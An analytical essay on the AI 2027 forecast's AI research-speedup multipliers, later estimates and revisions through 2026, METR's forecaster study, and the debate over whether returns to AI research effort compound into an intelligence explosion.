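The early part of each step takes the most calendar time because the multiplier starts low. The 95 human years before superintelligence pass in two months, so even a large error in the 95-year figure might matter less than a modest error in the first multiplier. But that error could be enormous, since the figure's 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

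All these dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made the same assumption about the coder but expected slower progress afterwards. Their combined median was 0.55 years for the first step and a year for the second.

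### How the multipliers were derived

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much a lab could gain from several uses of the superhuman coder's cheap labor. They also lowered their estimate because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

| Source of the change | Guessed range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Giving one project most of the chips at a time | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
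| Less wasted compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The midpoints multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5. They noted that the list leaves out help with choosing experiments, and that including it would raise the figure. But the same method gave an implausibly high result for the next milestone.

AI 2027 estimated the superhuman researcher's multiplier in three ways. The first added seven factors to the list, including up to 8x from putting more labor into research taste and up to 5x from better taste. The seven factors multiply to about 74, and combining them with the coder's own speedup gave a multiplier of 417.

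The second method began with a survey-based estimate that a lab whose staff all worked 30 times as fast would make progress 7 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. They then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave a multiplier of 26.

The third method started from the typical answer in the March 2024 interviews, which was that 30 fast AI copies of every colleague would make overall progress 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to estimate the speedup in algorithmic progress, because they attribute half of overall progress to algorithms. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for better researchers and got 24. Their final forecast was 25.

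#### Why multiplying guesses gives such high numbers

In the interviews, multiplying separate benefits also gave a higher estimate (14x) than asking directly (5x). Small errors in the same direction grow quickly when multiplied. If each of seven factors is 1.5 times its true value, their product is 17 times its true value, which is about the ratio of 417 to 25.

Besides counting some savings twice, people may find it easier to list ways AI could help than to anticipate obstacles.

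The interviewees' direct answers could still be wrong, because none of them had seen a lab like the one they were asked to imagine. The agreement between 26 and 24 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the second method relies on guesses and both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends.

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5.8 had no such check, because it came only from multiplying factors. If this method overstated the multiplier as much as it did in the interviews, the corrected figure would be about 2, and the step from coder to researcher would take almost nine months instead of five.

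The last two multipliers are extrapolations. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred from the same survey that a superintelligent researcher's better taste would make progress another ten times as fast, which gives a multiplier of 250. They multiplied that by 8 for artificial superintelligence, after reducing a higher figure to allow for diminishing returns.

### The forecast compared with later estimates

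*AI 2027* also has multipliers for dates that have now passed. The panel on its website showed 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025, 1.21 for August 2025 and 1.30 for December 2025. In the scenario's text, the multiplier is 1.5 by early 2026.

Most later forecasts estimate the speedup in overall progress or labor, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared with the multiplier in AI 2027. If algorithms supply half of overall progress, as the scenario assumes, the multiplier is 1 less than twice the overall speedup. An overall speedup of 1.2x therefore implies a multiplier of 1.4.

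| Date | Later estimate | Converted to a progress multiplier | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Amodei: about 5% overall | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| February 2026 | Amodei: 15–20% overall | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt: labor 1.55x as fast | 1.3 | At least 1.5 |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that Amodei meant overall progress by "total factor" speedup, and the third uses Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55. By these estimates, AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, though the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

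Other measures were also behind the forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the forecasters published in February 2026, found that quantitative measures, such as benchmark scores and compute, were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence happens in 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 moves the rise to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

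By August, they put the pace at 70% to 90%. The speedup from AI was further behind than the other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario, reversing the earlier comparison. The formula above converts 1.7x to a multiplier of 2.4, or about 2 if algorithms supply two thirds of progress. Both are well below the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, which the original forecast places in March 2027, so the five-month lead presumably rests on a different conversion.

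### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the method behind *AI 2027* with a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. The forecasters now calculate the speedup from the amount of coding labor, the supply of experiment compute and the quality of research taste, instead of guessing a multiplier for each milestone. In the model, automation increases gradually, and growth in compute and staff can slow down.

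The first milestone also changed to an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model projected full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it projected a smaller AI speedup to research before that point. The multiplier at low levels of automation, which people can try to measure today, therefore had a large effect on the forecast.

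The model divides the later stages by AI's research taste, which is its skill at choosing experiments. Once AI has automated coding, progress can keep accelerating only if that skill improves fast enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

#### Three revisions in 2026

The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length AI would need to reach to automate coding.

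The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) introduced a forecast based on how much AI speeds up software engineering. It extrapolates the speedup minus 1, so that no speedup counts as zero. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding 2x as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20x as fast. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder at around May 2028.

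Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is the weak point of the forecast. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its date. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the automated coder would arrive earlier, in about November 2027. But the surveys used different questions and samples, which can make growth look faster than it was. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

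The update combined this forecast with two others, based on AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can do. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. The update also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

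The largest revision came in November. In August, the chance of a 1.7x speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the team's. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

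Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reported speedups gave mid-2028. Running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulations in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the simulations also had to show a 1.2x speedup in May, because the runs that matched both figures were accelerating more slowly.

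Selecting runs this way treats 1.7x as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3x. When a measurement contradicts a model this strongly, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. The true speedup could well lie between the measured value and the model's prediction, which would put the date later than the selected runs suggest.

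Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, though not always by as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought it was most of a decade away. These forecasts all drew on METR's assessment, so they do not independently confirm one another.

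### METR's study of forecasters

Forecasters outside the *AI 2027* team were more doubtful in August 2025. In METR's pilot study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would triple in speed before 2029, and general forecasters gave a median 8%.

A tripling of overall progress corresponds to a multiplier of 5, the value *AI 2027* gives the superhuman coder. But the study required progress to average three times the old pace over two years, so a brief burst at that pace would not count. Progress at twice the old pace throughout 2027 and four times throughout 2028 would be just enough.

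METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI passed various tests. When told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the general forecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Assuming that AI outperformed people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little difference, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. Both groups thought that training after pretraining was the most likely source of a sharp acceleration, and that faster growth in physical compute was unlikely.

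The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median for each was above 18%, while the general forecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when the groups assumed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Many of the general forecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such large effects.

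The study had 18 participants, so its medians are fragile, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Some participants appear to have misunderstood the definition of a tripling. The study is most useful for identifying evidence that would change people's minds, and month-long research projects seem to be a better test than most benchmarks.

### Whether the acceleration compounds

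Cotra argues that the acceleration at Anthropic could compound very quickly. If researchers already do a year's worth of work in about a month, better AI will soon let them work even faster, which will bring the next improvement sooner. She writes that if the acceleration does compound, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Whether the speedup compounds depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort on it doubles. The analysis in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) centers on whether *r* is above or below 1.

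In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the amount of research it does is proportional to the quality of its software, and nothing else limits progress. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and below 1 they get slower. This is another way of writing the condition for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expressed in elasticities.

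The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 15 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

An *r* slightly above 1 therefore produces acceleration, but not a sudden explosion. The real process would differ from the table because *r* should fall as software approaches its physical limits.

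#### Estimates of r

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that *r* is about 4. They assume that it takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI equal to the median researcher, and 5 more to match the best one. The second stage therefore raises total effort from 10 years to 15, a 1.5-fold increase, or 0.58 doublings. They estimate that this stage makes AI about five times as productive at research, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives about 4. If the second stage took 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be 2.3.

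The same assumption produces the 19 years in their first table of milestones. A superintelligent researcher has to cover twice the gap between the median and the best, so total effort must grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If the second stage took 10 years instead of 5, the 19 years would become 60. The high value of *r* therefore results largely from their guess about how long the second stage takes, so it can't independently support their forecast.

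Davidson's estimates are lower. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by early 2025. He relies mainly on how much less compute newer methods need to match an older AI system. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses improvements that let AI do things it previously could not do at all. As an analogy, they argue that even the best human chess player could not match the top chess programs after billions of years of study. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such improvements, but they consider that too little.

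The objection is reasonable, because matching an old system with less compute is not the same as building a better one. But nobody has a good way to measure progress toward better systems, so the adjustment could be almost any size.

#### The case that progress slows down early

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the feedback loop will probably be weak or short-lived. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize their case, *r* is probably close to or below 1 after allowing for the experiment compute and data that research needs. Even if *r* starts above 1, it will soon fall below that, and software efficiency will grow less than tenfold before the acceleration ends. By Epoch AI's best guess, that gain equals no more than about a year of algorithmic progress at the recent rate.

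Experiment compute matters so much because past progress came from increases in both researchers and chips. Suppose software doubled 1.8 times whenever both doubled. If labor and compute contribute equally and the supply of chips stops growing, doubling labor alone has only half that effect, so the relevant *r* is 0.9. The historical trend would look strong enough to sustain an acceleration, even though AI labor alone could not sustain one.

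Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI research requires such a broad range of abilities that AI may automate much other work first. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from its use throughout the economy, since research and development has accounted for only about 20% of labor productivity growth.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments need compute and that most of AI's value may eventually come from outside research. They reply that *r* will probably stay well above 1, and that companies will automate AI research early because they have strong incentives and plenty of data on how to do it. AI's value in the wider economy is a weak objection to rapid progress, because a small part of the economy could still produce much better AI. The argument about experiment compute is harder to answer, because doing so requires knowing how well extra labor can replace missing chips.

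#### What the 2026 evidence changes

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links to work out what METR's assessment shows about each. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and this increased research labor more than he had expected. He also raised his estimate of the third link a little, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

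The second link, where compute shortages matter most, changed least. If extra labor were almost useless without extra chips, AI could hardly have caused most of a twofold acceleration while training compute grew as usual. But compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace, and a twofold acceleration is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so a lab that stopped expanding its compute might run out of improvements to find.

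Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable," and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the acceleration did not sustain itself. With *r* below 1, a lab's multiplier could still jump when AI took over the research, but each later improvement would take longer than the last.
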